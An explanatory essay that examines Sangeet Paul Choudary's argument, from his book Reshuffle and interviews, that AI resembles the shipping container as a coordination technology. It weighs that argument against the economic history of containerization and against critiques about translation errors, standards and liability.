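# Sangeet Paul Choudary's comparison of AI with the shipping container

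## What Choudary claims and where the comparison appears

Sangeet Paul Choudary, a writer on business strategy, argues that judging artificial intelligence by the tasks it automates is like judging the shipping container by the dock work it replaced. The container is a standard steel box that passes between ship, train and truck without anyone unpacking it. Dockworkers lost their jobs to it, but in Choudary's account the larger changes came later, when manufacturers reorganized production around freight they could rely on. He expects that the time AI saves on any one task will likewise matter less than how firms and industries reorganize around it.

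### Choudary and *Reshuffle*

Choudary made his reputation with *Platform Revolution*, a book he co-wrote about companies such as Airbnb and Uber, which make money by connecting buyers with sellers. He is a senior fellow at UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business and, according to The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, has advised the leaders of more than 40 Fortune 500 firms. The new book grew out of that advisory work. He told the interviewer that after his platform books succeeded, boards kept asking him what their platform strategy should be. He thought this was the wrong question, because they were trying to copy successful platforms when they needed to ask how platforms had changed the terms of competition. He now hears the same mistake when executives ask what their AI strategy should be.

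Choudary's book *Reshuffle: Who Wins When AI Restacks the Knowledge Economy* came out in July 2025. According to online reading notes titled *Reshuffle*, it won that year's Strategy Award from Thinkers50, which ranks management thinkers. The blurb in Open Library's catalogue entry for the book summarizes its thesis by describing AI "not as a smarter brain, but as a better glue."

Glue here means coordination, or getting separate people, firms or software systems to work together. According to the reading notes, Choudary calls the usual preoccupation with how well AI writes, codes and reasons the "intelligence distraction". He puts more weight on AI's ability to connect fragmented systems and make sense of inputs that share no common format. A model that can read one company's records and restate them in another company's format is useful as glue even if a competent clerk could do the same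 work.

Choudary looks for the effects at three levels. A task is part of a workflow, which a company arranges to solve a customer's problem, and the company operates among others that compete or collaborate with it. He told The Innovator that looking only at tasks is like tackling a complex mathematical problem by examining a single addition or subtraction. A task may lose its value even if AI makes it much faster, because the workflow that needed it has gone. Jeff Towson, a strategy consultant who made a podcast episode about the book, singles out the container as the book's example of the three levels in *4 GenAI Take-Aways from Sangeet Choudary's Book Reshuffle* (2025). In a related article, *4 GenAI Lessons from Choudary's Book Reshuffle*, Towson explains that the container first mattered as a tool, but that its second-order effects, the changes that followed as others adapted to it,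 were much greater.

Choudary uses this argument to criticize both camps in the debate over AI and jobs. Optimists often appeal to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount people use. They expect that as AI gets cheaper, people will find many more uses for it and the economy will grow. Pessimists expect AI to take jobs faster than new ones appear. Choudary thinks the economy can grow and still leave many people in a worse position, because whoever gains control of the reorganized system can take most of the increase. He cites the past 15 years of platform businesses as evidence. A reader could accept that AI will raise productivity indirectly and still doubt this further claim about power.

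### Three costs and three kinds of gain

Choudary explains the economics behind the thesis most plainly in *Why AI Works, But Your Strategy Doesn't*, episode 900 of CXOTalk, an interview programme for executives that Michael Krigsman hosts. He says any economic activity involves three costs. Production costs come from making the thing, transaction costs from dealing with outsiders such as customers, suppliers, distributors and regulators, and coordination costs from fitting inputs to outputs and organizing the work.

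When production costs fall, firms make more and benefit from economies of scale. When transaction costs fall, markets widen, eventually to the whole world. When coordination costs fall, the gain comes from "new forms of organizing". Choudary's example of this last case is the container, which cut the cost of coordinating the movement of goods. Manufacturers responded by assembling products from components made in many places. He says the book also connects coordination costs to the rise and decline of the Rust Belt, the old industrial region of the American Midwest and Northeast.

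The scheme matters for AI because a firm can use it to decide what sort of gain to look for. An executive who thinks of AI as a production technology will look for more output from the same staff. Choudary argues that AI also makes it easier to move information around a business and coordinate decisions, which gives the business reason to revise its workflows, division of labour and rules about who decides what.

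This reasoning resembles an earlier argument by the economist Ronald Coase, whom Choudary does not name in the CXOTalk conversation. In "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), Coase argued that firms exist, even though prices can direct production, because using the market is costly. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, and a firm saves much of that expense by putting people under a manager's direction. But directing people is costly too, and becomes more so as the firm grows. A firm therefore expands until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market.

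Coase's version is more exact than Choudary's about the direction of change. Coase considered inventions such as the telephone and the telegraph, which tend to enlarge firms by making it cheaper to organize work across distance. Most inventions also lower the cost of using the market, however, so firms grow or shrink depending on which cost falls further. Choudary's coordination cost covers both, since he applies it to work inside a company and, with the container, to the links between separate carriers and manufacturers. "New forms of organizing" could therefore mean larger or smaller firms, and he has described both. He says that after the container, manufacturers gave up vertical integration, in which one firm carries out many successive stages of production. With AI, he told the investor Jim O'Shaughnessy in The OSVerse's *How AI Will Reshape the Knowledge Economy*, he expects "a new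 form of reintegration", because a company that promises its customers an outcome has to control everything that affects it. The three-cost scheme is compatible with either result, so a firm cannot use it alone to decide which one to prepare for.

The container, too, lowered more than one kind of cost. Cranes did the work of gangs of dockworkers, which lowered the cost of producing transport. The *Reshuffle* reading notes list "single contracts" among the container's innovations, and replacing several contracts with one saves on transaction costs in Coase's sense. Agreement on a standard box most clearly lowered coordination costs. When Choudary credits the reorganization of manufacturing to coordination costs, he is judging which of several falling costs had the largest effect, and only the history of freight can settle whether he is right.

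### What the comparison is for

Choudary explained to Krigsman why he uses the container. People are "very obsessed" with whether AI is good enough or intelligent enough, he said, while the AI they already have is "massively underutilized" because they apply it only to speeding up existing work. The container helps him make this point because it has no intelligence. The show notes for MINDSET ZONE's *How AI Reshuffles Industries* (2025) similarly describe his examples, the container and the QR code, as "dumb" technologies that nonetheless restructured global systems.

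Choudary wants the comparison to change the questions that managers ask. He defines strategy as the answer to two questions, where to play and how to win. A company that asks what it should do with AI has already assumed that it will stay in its present business and compete in its present way. Choudary wants it to ask which assumptions that business rests on, and which of them AI has made false. Manufacturers once assumed that freight was unreliable, so they kept suppliers close or did the work themselves. Many firms today assume that knowledge work is expensive. Choudary says its cost has already collapsed for only some forms of knowledge work, such as document translation.

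Choudary applies the same reasoning to employees. In BCG Henderson Institute's *Reshuffle with Sangeet Paul Choudary*, a podcast interview, he argues that AI can change how companies compete, that organizations will have to change in response, and that jobs will then change to suit the organizations. Someone who checks a job description for tasks that AI cannot yet do is therefore focusing on the wrong thing. On CXOTalk he added that such a person makes two bad assumptions: that AI will stop improving and that the system around the job will stay the same.

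The shipping container shows that a technology with no intelligence in it can reorganize an industry, which is enough to answer anyone who thinks AI must become much smarter before it matters. But AI may not have the same effect, because Choudary selects technologies that are famous for their wide effects, and plenty of inventions have made a task quicker without changing much else. The claim that companies are underusing the AI they already have would need evidence from companies, which the container's history does not provide.

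When a CXOTalk viewer asked whether any study had compared the gains from doing existing tasks more efficiently with the gains from new capabilities, Choudary replied that researchers can measure the tasks they can see, but the reorganized system does not exist yet. He said studies of the question would yield trends and signals rather than exact numbers, and he advised forming a view of the future, placing bets on it and revising them. That is reasonable advice for a manager, but it also makes the thesis hard to refute in the short run, because a supporter can blame any disappointing result on a failure to reorganize.

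Choudary chose to rely heavily on historical analogies where he might have used data. He told O'Shaughnessy that he wanted the book's concepts to last even though its examples from the AI of 2025 would not. By then he had spent a year checking the concepts against events to see where they applied, and he was preparing an updated edition with, he said, "a lot more nuance".

### Where the comparison appears

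The book came out first, in July 2025. In an interview with The Innovator in the months after publication, Choudary told the container story at length and said the book opens with Singapore, which bet early on the shift in trade that the container caused. The reading notes also place the container at the start. Towson's podcast summary came out in August 2025.

Two more versions date from 14 November 2025. One is the live CXOTalk conversation, which CXOTalk had announced for that day in its newsletter. The other is Choudary's appearance on Ana Melikian's MINDSET ZONE podcast, where the container segment begins at 15:44 and leads into a discussion of second-order effects and new inequalities. He also talked about container shipping on The Futurists podcast, in an episode listed on Provoke.fm as *The AI Reshuffle*.

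The conversation with O'Shaughnessy, episode 323 of the *Infinite Loops* podcast, probably dates from mid-2026, because in it Choudary directs listeners to the book's companion website, which he launched on 31 May 2026, and says the new edition is due the same year. Here he uses the container partly as a contrast with AI. The container worked because trains, trucks and ships all used one agreed format, whereas he thinks AI can link parties that have not agreed on anything. According to the reading notes, he had already drawn this distinction in the book, so he has used the container from the start both as a model for AI and as a contrast to it. In the same conversation he made a much larger comparison, likening AI to the beginning of agriculture.

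Choudary develops the thesis from different starting points in other writings. In *AI's Big Payoff Is Coordination, Not Automation*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* on 25 February 2026, Choudary (2026) presents AI as a way to cut "translation" costs, which arise when teams, tools and data cannot work together without someone converting between them. In *How to reimagine your work in the age of AI*, Choudary (2026) introduced newsletter subscribers to the companion website, which began as a plan for a second book and became an interactive map of the concepts in *Reshuffle*. The map has a thread on coordination and separate paths for jobs, organizations, ecosystems and the wider economy.

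In the newsletter itself, Choudary often uses railroads instead of the container. In a post of 5 October titled *The problem with agentic AI in 2025*, Choudary (2025) recounts how towns that had each set their clocks by the sun had to adopt standard time zones once fast trains connected them, and how national markets followed. Barcodes, another of the book's parallels, spread differently from the container. According to the reading notes, Walmart was powerful enough to impose them on its suppliers.

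## How the container changed ports, factories and trade

On CXOTalk, Choudary described the container's history as a chain of five changes. Cranes replaced dockworkers. Ships, trains and trucks adopted a common box, which made delivery reliable. Manufacturers then no longer had to make everything themselves or keep their suppliers nearby, and eventually "even countries rose and fell" depending on how they fitted into the new supply chains. The evidence is strong for the changes at the docks and for the importance of the common box. It is weaker for the later changes, which also had other causes, and weakest for the Rust Belt.

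### Cranes and dockworkers

Before the container, manufactured goods usually travelled as break-bulk cargo, which dockworkers loaded and unloaded piece by piece. Marc Levinson, in *The Box That Shrank the World*, describes a 1954 voyage of the freighter *Warrior* from Brooklyn to Bremerhaven, Germany, with 194,582 bags, barrels, crates and cartons. Workers carried each item from a truck or train to a warehouse and then into the hold, and workers in Germany did the reverse. The crossing took ten and a half days, but some of the cargo spent more than three months in transit. Loading and unloading made up over a third of the voyage's cost.

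Malcom McLean, who owned a large American trucking company, wanted to keep his freight off congested highways. On 26 April 1956 a crane in Newark, New Jersey, lifted 58 aluminium truck bodies onto his converted tanker, the *Ideal X*, which reached Houston five days later. McLean's accountants put the cost of loading it at 15.8 cents a ton, against $5.83 for an average break-bulk ship. This 97% saving applies only to loading, not to the whole cost of moving the goods, and is based on the company's own figures for one ship.

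Later measurements also show very large gains. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) describes a purpose-built crane that started work in 1959 and moved 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times the average for a gang of dockworkers. It also cites McKinsey figures for Britain and Europe, where dock labour productivity rose from 1.7 tons an hour in 1965 to 30 in 1970–71. The *Reshuffle* reading notes are therefore wrong to say that the container "didn't speed up any individual operation." But Choudary himself calls faster cargo handling the container's first-order effect, meaning the direct change to the task.

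Even this direct effect required some reorganizing. Railways and ship lines had used steel containers since the 1920s, but Levinson explains that these saved little money because they were awkward to handle and hard to reuse. One docker had to climb a ladder to hook each box to a winch, and another had to climb up to unhook it in the hold. Most boxes made a single one-way trip because nobody could find freight for the return. McLean saved money because he adapted the ship, the crane and the truck to one another.

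Dockworkers lost work to the container, but their unions influenced who bore the losses. New York and London each had more than 50,000 registered dockworkers in the early 1950s. Levinson, in *What's at Stake in the Longshore Negotiations*, recounts how the International Longshoremen's Association, the union on the US Atlantic coast, accepted containers in 1965 in return for a guaranteed income for New York dockers who lost work. The remaining workforce was much smaller and far better paid. A tax on each container entering the port funded the guarantee and encouraged traffic to move south to ports such as Savannah, Houston and Charleston.

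Choudary attributes the jobs that people gained and lost to supply chains rather than ports. This understates the losses on the waterfront, which Levinson puts in the millions. But Levinson also describes millions of manufacturing workers who lost their jobs because their factories could not compete with Chinese ones, which relied on cheap container freight to reach foreign customers.

### Agreement on one box

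After the *Ideal X*, ship lines and railways built containers in whatever sizes suited them. Some were 17 feet long, others 28 or 35, and most of the 58,000 privately owned containers in the United States in 1959 were shorter than 8 feet. A container that fitted one company's ships might not fit another's trucks, and each ship line might have to install its own cranes at every port it used.

In 1961, the US Federal Maritime Board set standard container sizes of 8 feet wide, 8 feet high and 10, 20, 30 or 40 feet long. Only container ships designed for these sizes could receive federal construction subsidies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted the same lengths in 1964, along with some smaller sizes that the Europeans favoured. In 1965, it agreed rules for strength and lifting. According to Bernhofen and colleagues, leasing companies then had a reason to expand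 their fleets, so shippers could rent containers instead of buying them.

Choudary is right to treat the standard as a turning point, because the industry responded to it almost at once. Over a few weeks in the summer of 1965, shipowners in the United States and Europe announced 26 projects to convert break-bulk ships. Container ships first crossed the Atlantic in 1966, and within three years they carried almost all the trade on that route.

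His remark that trucks, trains and ships "agreed on a common standard" leaves out a good deal of conflict. Agreement came nearly a decade after McLean's first voyage, and the US government used subsidies to encourage it. Dockers went on strike, and railways and ship lines feared having to replace expensive equipment. Regulators insisted that freight rates depend on what was in the box, although a container of furniture costs as much to haul as a container of cigarettes. In *Predicting the effects of AI on labor markets*, a blog post about Levinson's book *The Box*, Greenspun (2026) blames government intervention for delaying the full benefits to shippers and consumers by 15 to 20 years, until the 1980s.

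Choudary also says that freight could now move "completely seamlessly" from source to destination, which is still not quite true. ISO chose 40 feet as the full size because most US states did not allow longer truck trailers. The states later relaxed their limits, and a considerable share of American domestic freight now travels in 53-foot containers, which ships rarely carry. Warehouses near some ports therefore unpack imports from 40-foot containers and repack them into 53-foot ones for the road, since two of these hold the contents of three 40-foot containers. Levinson calls this lock-in, in which people keep using a technology because changing it would cost too much.

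### Reliable delivery

Choudary's argument depends on reliability rather than speed. A factory can plan around a shipment that always takes 40 days more easily than one that usually takes 20 but occasionally takes 40. Towson, summarizing the book, says companies used to keep big inventories everywhere because they could not count on shipping.

The following calculation is an illustration, with invented numbers. A factory uses 100 units of a part every day, and the time its supplier takes to deliver varies around an average in a bell curve. The factory wants a 95% chance of not running out while it waits for a delivery. It needs a reserve, known as safety stock, of this size:

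safety stock = 1.65 × daily use × standard deviation of delivery time

The standard deviation measures how far delivery times typically differ from the average, and a reserve of 1.65 standard deviations covers 95% of cases. If the standard deviation is 7 days, the factory, which uses 100 units a day, must hold 1.65 × 100 × 7 = 1,155 units in reserve, more than eleven days' supply. If the standard deviation falls to 2 days, 330 units are enough.

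The formula does not include the average delivery time, so a buyer needs no more safety stock for an overseas supplier than for one in the next town if their delivery times vary by the same number of days. Distance still adds cost, because the buyer has more goods in transit at any moment. At 100 units a day, a 34-day journey keeps 3,400 units in transit.

The figures economists usually cite for the container cover speed, theft and damage, but not how much delivery times varied. The journey between Europe and Australia fell from 70 days to 34, and insurance on that route fell from 24 pence a ton to 4. Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *All aboard*, cite one port where ships' average stay dropped from 8 days to 11 hours. Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua (2018), in *The Local Impact of Containerization*, cite an estimate that theft caused losses of roughly 25% in the break-bulk era and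 almost none afterwards. Delivery times very likely became more consistent too, because the container eliminated as many as a dozen separate handlings, each of which could go wrong, and ports with fewer dockworkers were less exposed to strikes.

Manufacturers eventually held less stock. Ganapati and Wong (2023), in *How Far Goods Travel*, report that the ratio of inventory to sales in US manufacturing was about 1.7 before 1990 and averaged about 1.3 between 2000 and 2019. They connect the fall to cheaper and more reliable transport, which encouraged just-in-time production, where parts arrive only as the factory needs them. But the fall came more than 20 years after container ships first crossed the Atlantic, and by then companies also had much better computers for managing orders and stock. The figures are consistent with Choudary's account but cannot show how much of the change was due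 to the container.

It is hard to show that freight became cheaper. Levinson credits the container with dramatically lowering the cost of shipping. But in a 2007 survey of transport costs, the economist David Hummels found that ocean freight rates rose between 1974 and 1984, after the United States had adopted containers. Bernhofen and colleagues report that he found higher fuel prices after the 1970s oil shock had eroded the savings, and that he suggested the real gains might lie in better service. Hummels also found in the survey that container prices fell rapidly between 1985 and 2004.

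Ocean freight rates also exclude costs on land and in port. In one estimate from before the container, port costs made up 48.7% of the total cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France, while the ocean voyage made up 24.4%. The price evidence fits Choudary's account better than Levinson's. If trade boomed during a decade when measured ocean rates were not falling, faster and more dependable delivery explains the boom better than cheap voyages do.

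### Factories and their suppliers

Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit was the most famous of the old integrated factories. Rubber, sand and iron ore arrived at one end, and finished cars left at the other. Ganapati and Wong describe a similar complex near Chicago, the Hawthorne Works, where 40,000 people made 43,000 varieties of telephone equipment and many of its components. By contrast, iPhone production directly involves 43 countries.

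Levinson argues that cheaper freight caused this change. Manufacturers replaced large integrated plants with small ones that each specialized in a single product, such as ball bearings, and shipped it to other factories. By the 1990s, fewer than a third of the containers unloaded at Los Angeles and similar ports carried finished consumer goods. Most carried parts and materials for American factories.

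These examples show that manufacturing changed, but not how much of the change the container caused. Bernhofen and colleagues tried to measure its effect on trade. They recorded when each of 157 countries first handled containers at a port or railway terminal, and followed trade between pairs of countries from 1962 to 1990. A pair counted as containerized once both countries had facilities. Among 22 industrialized countries, they estimated that after 15 years containerization had made trade about 1,240% higher than it would otherwise have been. Using the same method, they estimated that a free-trade agreement raised trade by about 68%.

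The estimate may not reflect the container's effect alone, because countries did not adopt containers at random. In the sample of all 157 countries, trade between future adopters was growing faster even before containers arrived. Among industrialized countries, this difference did not appear in the main analysis but did appear in some variations of it. Bernhofen and colleagues therefore advise caution in attributing the increase to the container.

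They also made a stricter comparison, between goods that fit in containers and goods that do not, using a list that German engineers drew up in 1968. Among industrialized countries that had adopted containers, trade in the goods that fit grew by an extra 17.4% over five years. This figure is more likely to reflect cause and effect, but it excludes any benefit that both kinds of goods received from better ports and railways, so the true effect could be well above it. Brooks and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing that containerization "caused" trade to grow by more than 1,000%, a stronger claim than the study can support.

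Tariffs were also falling in the same years. One well-known analysis, which Bernhofen and colleagues discuss, found that tariff cuts explained more than three times as much of the growth in trade among rich countries as falling transport costs did. But it covered only finished goods, so it did not account for trade in parts.

Trade figures like these do not show whether companies stopped making their own components. The economist Richard Baldwin, in *The Great Convergence* (2016), argues that communications technology was the main reason companies moved stages of production abroad. In Baldwin's account, cheap transport allowed countries to specialize in different finished goods, but for a long time manufacturers still made most of each product in one place. A company that moves one stage of production overseas has to send designs and technical knowledge with it and supervise the work from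 a distance. This became practical on a large scale only around 1990, when computers and cheap telecommunications made it easy to share information across borders.

The timing supports Baldwin. By 1983, 122 of the 157 countries Bernhofen and colleagues studied had begun handling containers. The early export booms Levinson describes were largely in finished goods, such as Japanese televisions and Korean clothing. Levinson argues that low wages alone cannot explain the rise of Asian manufacturing, because wages had been low for decades before the factories moved. Similarly, the container alone cannot explain the supply chains Baldwin describes, because containers had been crossing the Pacific for about 20 years when those chains took off.

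Companies probably needed both containers and communications technology. In one of Levinson's own examples, a British clothing chain transmits a dress pattern to a factory in Bangladesh, and the finished order comes back in a container. Baldwin's explanation also fits Choudary's broader view, since communications technology lowers the cost of coordination too. But it means Choudary gives the container too much credit when he says reliable shipping changed the logic of manufacturing.

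### Ports, regions and countries

The container made some ports and ruined others. Manhattan was the largest port in the world in 1956 and no longer handles freight. Only two of today's ten largest American ports, Norfolk and Los Angeles, were in the top ten before the container. In Britain, London and Liverpool lost their dominance to Tilbury and Felixstowe. Some ports' early success with containers did not last. Baltimore, Belfast and Melbourne each once ranked among the world's 20 largest container ports but have since dropped down the list.

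Brooks and colleagues studied how container ports affected the surrounding regions. Prosperous places may have attracted the ports in the first place, so the researchers used harbour depth in the 1950s to isolate the ports' effect. Container ships sit much deeper in the water than older ships, which made harbours that were already very deep cheaper to convert. They estimated that US counties within 100 km of a container port gained about 70% more population between 1950 and 2010 as a result. Employment rose by less, wages hardly changed, and the effect disappeared beyond about 300 km. Most of the growth occurred in counties that started with few people and little manufacturing, where land for a terminal was cheap.

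Ducruet and colleagues applied a similar method to port cities around the world. They found that cities with naturally deep water gained a lot of shipping, but the average city gained no population from it. Container terminals occupy land that people and businesses could otherwise use, and they bring noise, pollution and heavy traffic. The ports of Antwerp and Rotterdam take up more than 30% of their metropolitan areas. The American study counted everyone within 100 km, including people who lived far enough from the terminal to avoid these problems, which may partly explain its more favorable result. Ducruet and colleagues estimate that containerization made the world as a whole 3.4% better off, after allowing for the drawbacks to port cities.

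Choudary's main example of a winner is Singapore, which received its first container services in 1972. Its port handled a record 39 million standard 20-foot units in 2023, according to Fortune (2024), and was second only to Shanghai. The port clearly benefited from adopting containers early, but the effect on the country's wealth is harder to judge because Singapore was also recruiting foreign manufacturers in those years.

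Ducruet and colleagues simulated what would happen if China developed competing ports in the region. In the simulation, Singapore lost about half of its shipping, but its GDP rose by 1% because land and workers moved into more productive uses. The model starts from the economy of 1990, when Singapore was already rich, so the port may well have mattered more in the 1970s. Still, the result counts against using a port's traffic to measure a country's economic power, as the reading notes come close to doing when they describe Singapore as a "coordination hub".

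Few people foresaw which places would benefit. In the late 1950s the Harvard economist Benjamin Chinitz predicted that containers would help New York's factories by making it cheaper to reach customers in the South, and would hardly affect the city's clothing industry. Instead, cheap freight exposed that industry to imports from Asia. This supports Choudary's view that a technology's indirect effects can be larger than its direct ones, although Chinitz was considering indirect effects too and still got their direction wrong.

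The Rust Belt is a poor example of a region that the container ruined. Simeon Alder, David Lagakos and Lee Ohanian, in *Competitive Pressure and the Decline of the Rust Belt* (2014), attribute much of its decline to weak competition. A few companies dominated industries such as steel, cars and rubber, and powerful unions could claim part of the return on any new investment. The companies therefore had little reason to invest in better methods, so productivity grew slowly and employment shifted to other parts of the United States.

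The Rust Belt had about half of US manufacturing jobs in 1950 and about a third in 2000, and most of the fall came before the mid-1980s. Its share was already falling in the 1950s, before containers entered international trade in 1966. Imports that arrived by container may have hurt the region later, but global supply chains cannot explain why factory jobs had already begun moving from the Midwest to the South.

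## How Choudary applies the pattern to knowledge work

Choudary matches each stage of the freight story with something in office work. Costly, unreliable shipping corresponds to costly expert work, and the integrated factory to the workflows, jobs and firms that people built around that cost. Global supply chains correspond to arrangements that mostly do not exist yet, so this part of the comparison is a forecast.

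### From unreliable freight to costly expertise

Professional firms fit the comparison most easily. Choudary told O'Shaughnessy that they could keep expertise in-house and charge for access to it because clients had no cheap way to get it elsewhere. He said earlier machines did not threaten this business because they took over work that could be written as fixed steps, whereas much expert work is tacit, meaning that people can do it without being able to state the full procedure. For example, an analyst studying a market uses what they have already found to decide what to look at next, and no rulebook defines a good enough answer. In The OSVerse interview, Choudary said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can already produce a very good market analysis.

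The analogy fits loosely at this first step. The container probably helped manufacturers mainly by making deliveries reliable, while AI's clearest effect on expert work is to lower its price. A company that reorganizes around AI has to be able to rely on the AI's output, as factories had to rely on deliveries.

The counterpart of the integrated factory can be as small as one job. On CXOTalk, Choudary gave the example of the typist. Before word processors, changing a document took a lot of work, so employers valued people who typed well. Word processors made changes almost effortless. The typist's job disappeared, even though people still did the typing, because anyone could now type badly and fix the mistakes. He concludes that a team should ask why a workflow exists before using AI to cut it from ten days to three.

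Choudary expects that when one scarce thing becomes plentiful, something else will become scarce. In plastics, finding a new compound used to require many laboratory tests. AI can now propose compounds, he says, so the harder problem is matching each one to a manufacturing process and a customer's needs. His other example is the anaesthetist. He says machines perform "every single task" in the operating room, but anaesthetists still earn high salaries because someone has to manage the risk to the patient. He exaggerates the automation, since anaesthetists still insert breathing tubes by hand, but hospitals do pay them largely to keep patients safe.

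Choudary's closest example of a finished new arrangement is Shein, the Chinese fast-fashion company. Shein looks for trends on social media, orders 50 to 100 units of a new design from partner factories and makes more of whatever sells. But it had built this system before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Its success is evidence that data can reorganize manufacturing, but we can learn little from it about what cheap expert work will do.

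### Unbundling and rebundling

Choudary calls a job, a workflow or a firm a "bundle" because it joins pieces of work that could in principle be separate. Unbundling happens when a new technology removes the reason for keeping the pieces together. Rebundling joins them in a new arrangement, often under someone else's control.

Choudary's example in the interview is consulting. A client who hires consultants typically buys research, analysis, recommendations and an outsider's authority in one package. With AI, the client can do some of this work itself, and the companies that supply the models take over some more, leaving the consulting firm with the rest. Choudary says the firm has to decide what to do with that remaining work and what new work to move towards. He does not say what the new work will be, so the example explains unbundling much better than rebundling.

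Choudary says some businesses can keep their income better than others when AI takes over their work. A copywriter has nothing else to sell if AI writes acceptable copy. An auditor may lose just as much of the work, but clients will keep paying for the auditor's signature that the law still requires on their accounts. Unbundling can also let in competitors from other industries. Companies that ran contact centres and trained staff for them used to provide customer support, but Microsoft and Salesforce can now enter the business with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf.

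Choudary's example of a rebundling that has already happened is from the arrival of cloud software. Adobe successfully moved its design programs online but kept the file as the basic unit, so colleagues could comment on a design but not really share it. Figma, a competitor that started in the cloud, stored buttons, icons and other design elements in a library for the whole organization. Marketing and sales staff could then work on a design alongside the designer. He thinks Figma now faces the same threat from AI companies that it once posed to Adobe.

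This kind of change is common in software. In *AI, tools and transformation*, Evans describes "a continuous and organic flow of bundling and unbundling" among the hundreds of applications a large company uses. If such changes happen all the time, spotting one does not show that a shift as large as the one the container caused has begun.

Unbundling also has a drawback, because every new division of work creates a hand-off. The notes to the CXOTalk episode warn that when AI speeds up marketing more than sales, or engineering more than operations, the business as a whole can slow down. The container made hand-offs between factories cheap, so Choudary's comparison holds only if something does the same for knowledge work.

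### Coordination without consensus

Choudary's candidate is cheaper translation between different parties' data, formats and vocabularies. He says people have noticed that AI makes prediction and the generation of text and images cheaper, but have missed that it does the same for translation. A model trained on many fields can convert an architect's specification into terms a builder's purchasing system can use, even if nobody has written software to link the two.

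He told O'Shaughnessy that the two main ways to coordinate many separate parties used to be agreement, as with the container, and power. Platforms such as Facebook and Amazon spent heavily to attract users and then made everyone else follow their rules. Choudary argues that AI offers a third way, which he calls coordination without consensus, because each party can keep its own format while AI translates between them.

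If Choudary is right, AI can provide the benefits of a standard without the years of conflict it took to agree on a standard shipping container.

A simple count shows the attraction. Suppose a project uses ten software tools. Linking each pair directly requires this many two-way translators:

10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45

With a common standard, ten tools need only ten adapters, but the toolmakers have to agree on the standard first. Adding an eleventh tool would require ten more translators without the standard, or one more adapter with it. A general AI translator could remove the need for both the programming and the negotiation.

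### The construction case

Choudary's main example is construction. Autodesk and Bentley sell design software to architects and engineers, and each has its own formats. The builders who work from these designs use other tools. He says new AI companies are building a layer that reads all the formats and gives the client one view of the project, whichever tools the teams use, rather than trying to beat Autodesk at design.

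Alain Waha, chief technology officer of the engineering firm Buro Happold, supports this account in Bricks and Bytes' *Buro Happold's CTO on Why AEC Should Stop Chasing Esperanto*. The construction industry spent decades trying to create one digital language for everyone, with little success. About 90% of its firms have fewer than 50 employees and cannot afford large integration projects. Waha would rather build the equivalent of Google Translate than teach everyone Esperanto. Language models can already check a drawing against a contract, or find the documents behind a building's structural system, which might take an engineer several hours.

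Few firms have got that far. In a 2025 survey of more than 2,200 professionals by RICS, the surveyors' professional body, 45% said their organizations did not use AI, and fewer than 1% said their organizations had built it into multiple processes. Choudary describes what start-ups are attempting in an industry that has not yet reorganized around their products.

He also does not expect the different formats to coexist for long. Once enough clients make decisions through the layer, he says, its owner will want to "flip it and enforce the interfaces" on the companies that make the design tools. This is plausible because the layer needs its own way to represent a beam or a floor in order to show a single view of a building. If everyone comes to depend on that representation, it becomes a standard without any formal agreement.

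Coordination without consensus may therefore be a step toward the power to dictate terms. Earlier platforms needed years of investors' money to gain that power, whereas an AI layer can start with the files its customers already have. Autodesk and Bentley could respond by restricting access to their formats. But if the layer succeeds, a builder who adopted it to escape Autodesk's formats may end up depending on the layer's owner instead.

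### What errors cost

The count of translators leaves out mistakes. Suppose AI translates 98% of hand-offs correctly, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that each error is independent of the others. The chance that a record passes through ten hand-offs in a row without an error is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Almost one record in five would arrive with a mistake. For 99% of records to arrive without one, each hand-off would have to be about 99.9% accurate.

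Errors may not be independent. If the model keeps failing on the same few difficult records, as many as 98% of records could come through correctly. The construction layer also avoids a long chain of translations because it reads each tool directly. But if errors are independent, a view that combines ten readings, each 98% reliable, still has only an 82% chance of being entirely correct.

Once programmers fix a mistake in an ordinary adapter, the adapter will handle the same input correctly every time, but a model that interprets each document afresh needs continual checking. Waha makes a similar point about engineering, where a model gives the most likely answer rather than a guaranteed one. He wants engineers to use the time they save to review the output instead of taking on more work.

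That review can use up the savings, so the useful measure is the cost of a translation that someone can act on. In Fortune's *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won't* (2026), a contributor who helped build the translation company Smartling around AI argues that a cheap translation has limited value if people must spend too long correcting it. Smartling sells translation services and has an interest in the argument, but the point applies equally to files and data.

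A company could avoid some of this checking by having AI write the 45 ordinary translators and engineers test them once. This would lower translation costs, as Choudary predicts, without relying on a model's output at every hand-off. The approach works best where formats are stable and documents are regular, and less well for emails, drawings and contracts.

### What a standard settles

One of the more direct replies to Choudary's idea comes from the container industry. Echave is head of standards at DCSA, which develops digital standards for container shipping. In *Standards in the age of AI*, Echave accepts that AI can read bills of lading, emails and port messages in almost any form. But a prototype that does this handles few shipments, with people nearby to catch errors, while a working system must handle thousands across carriers, ports, banks and customs authorities, and keep records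 that others can audit.

Echave also argues that AI does not eliminate the work of interpretation, because the model has to repeat it for every message, at a cost each time. The industry could instead agree once on what a shipment event or a location code means. Echave's employer exists to write such standards. The cost argument will weaken if models keep getting cheaper, but the reliability argument is stronger. Experienced staff know which email to trust and which field is usually wrong, and an AI agent does not automatically have this knowledge of its organization.

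Translation also cannot resolve some disagreements. Suppose one carrier records a container as "arrived" when the ship reaches port, and another when the crane puts the container on the quay. AI can explain the difference, but it cannot decide which moment counts under a contract that penalizes late arrival, because that depends on what the parties agreed.

Liability raises the same problem. If AI misreads the size of a steel beam and the builder orders the wrong one, the loss could fall on the architect, the builder or the company that runs the translation layer. A standard does not settle every such dispute, but it lets a court or an insurer check whether the architect's file met the standard and whether the builder's software read the file as the standard requires. Without a standard, the parties need to agree by contract who checks the translation and who pays for mistakes.

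Choudary's examples of the anaesthetist and the auditor offer a partial reply. He expects responsibility to become more valuable as AI takes over routine work, and people who can carry risk to earn more. But an auditor's signature has value because law and professional rules define what it means, and those rules are a form of agreement. Even if AI spares companies from agreeing on formats, they may still have to agree on who is responsible.

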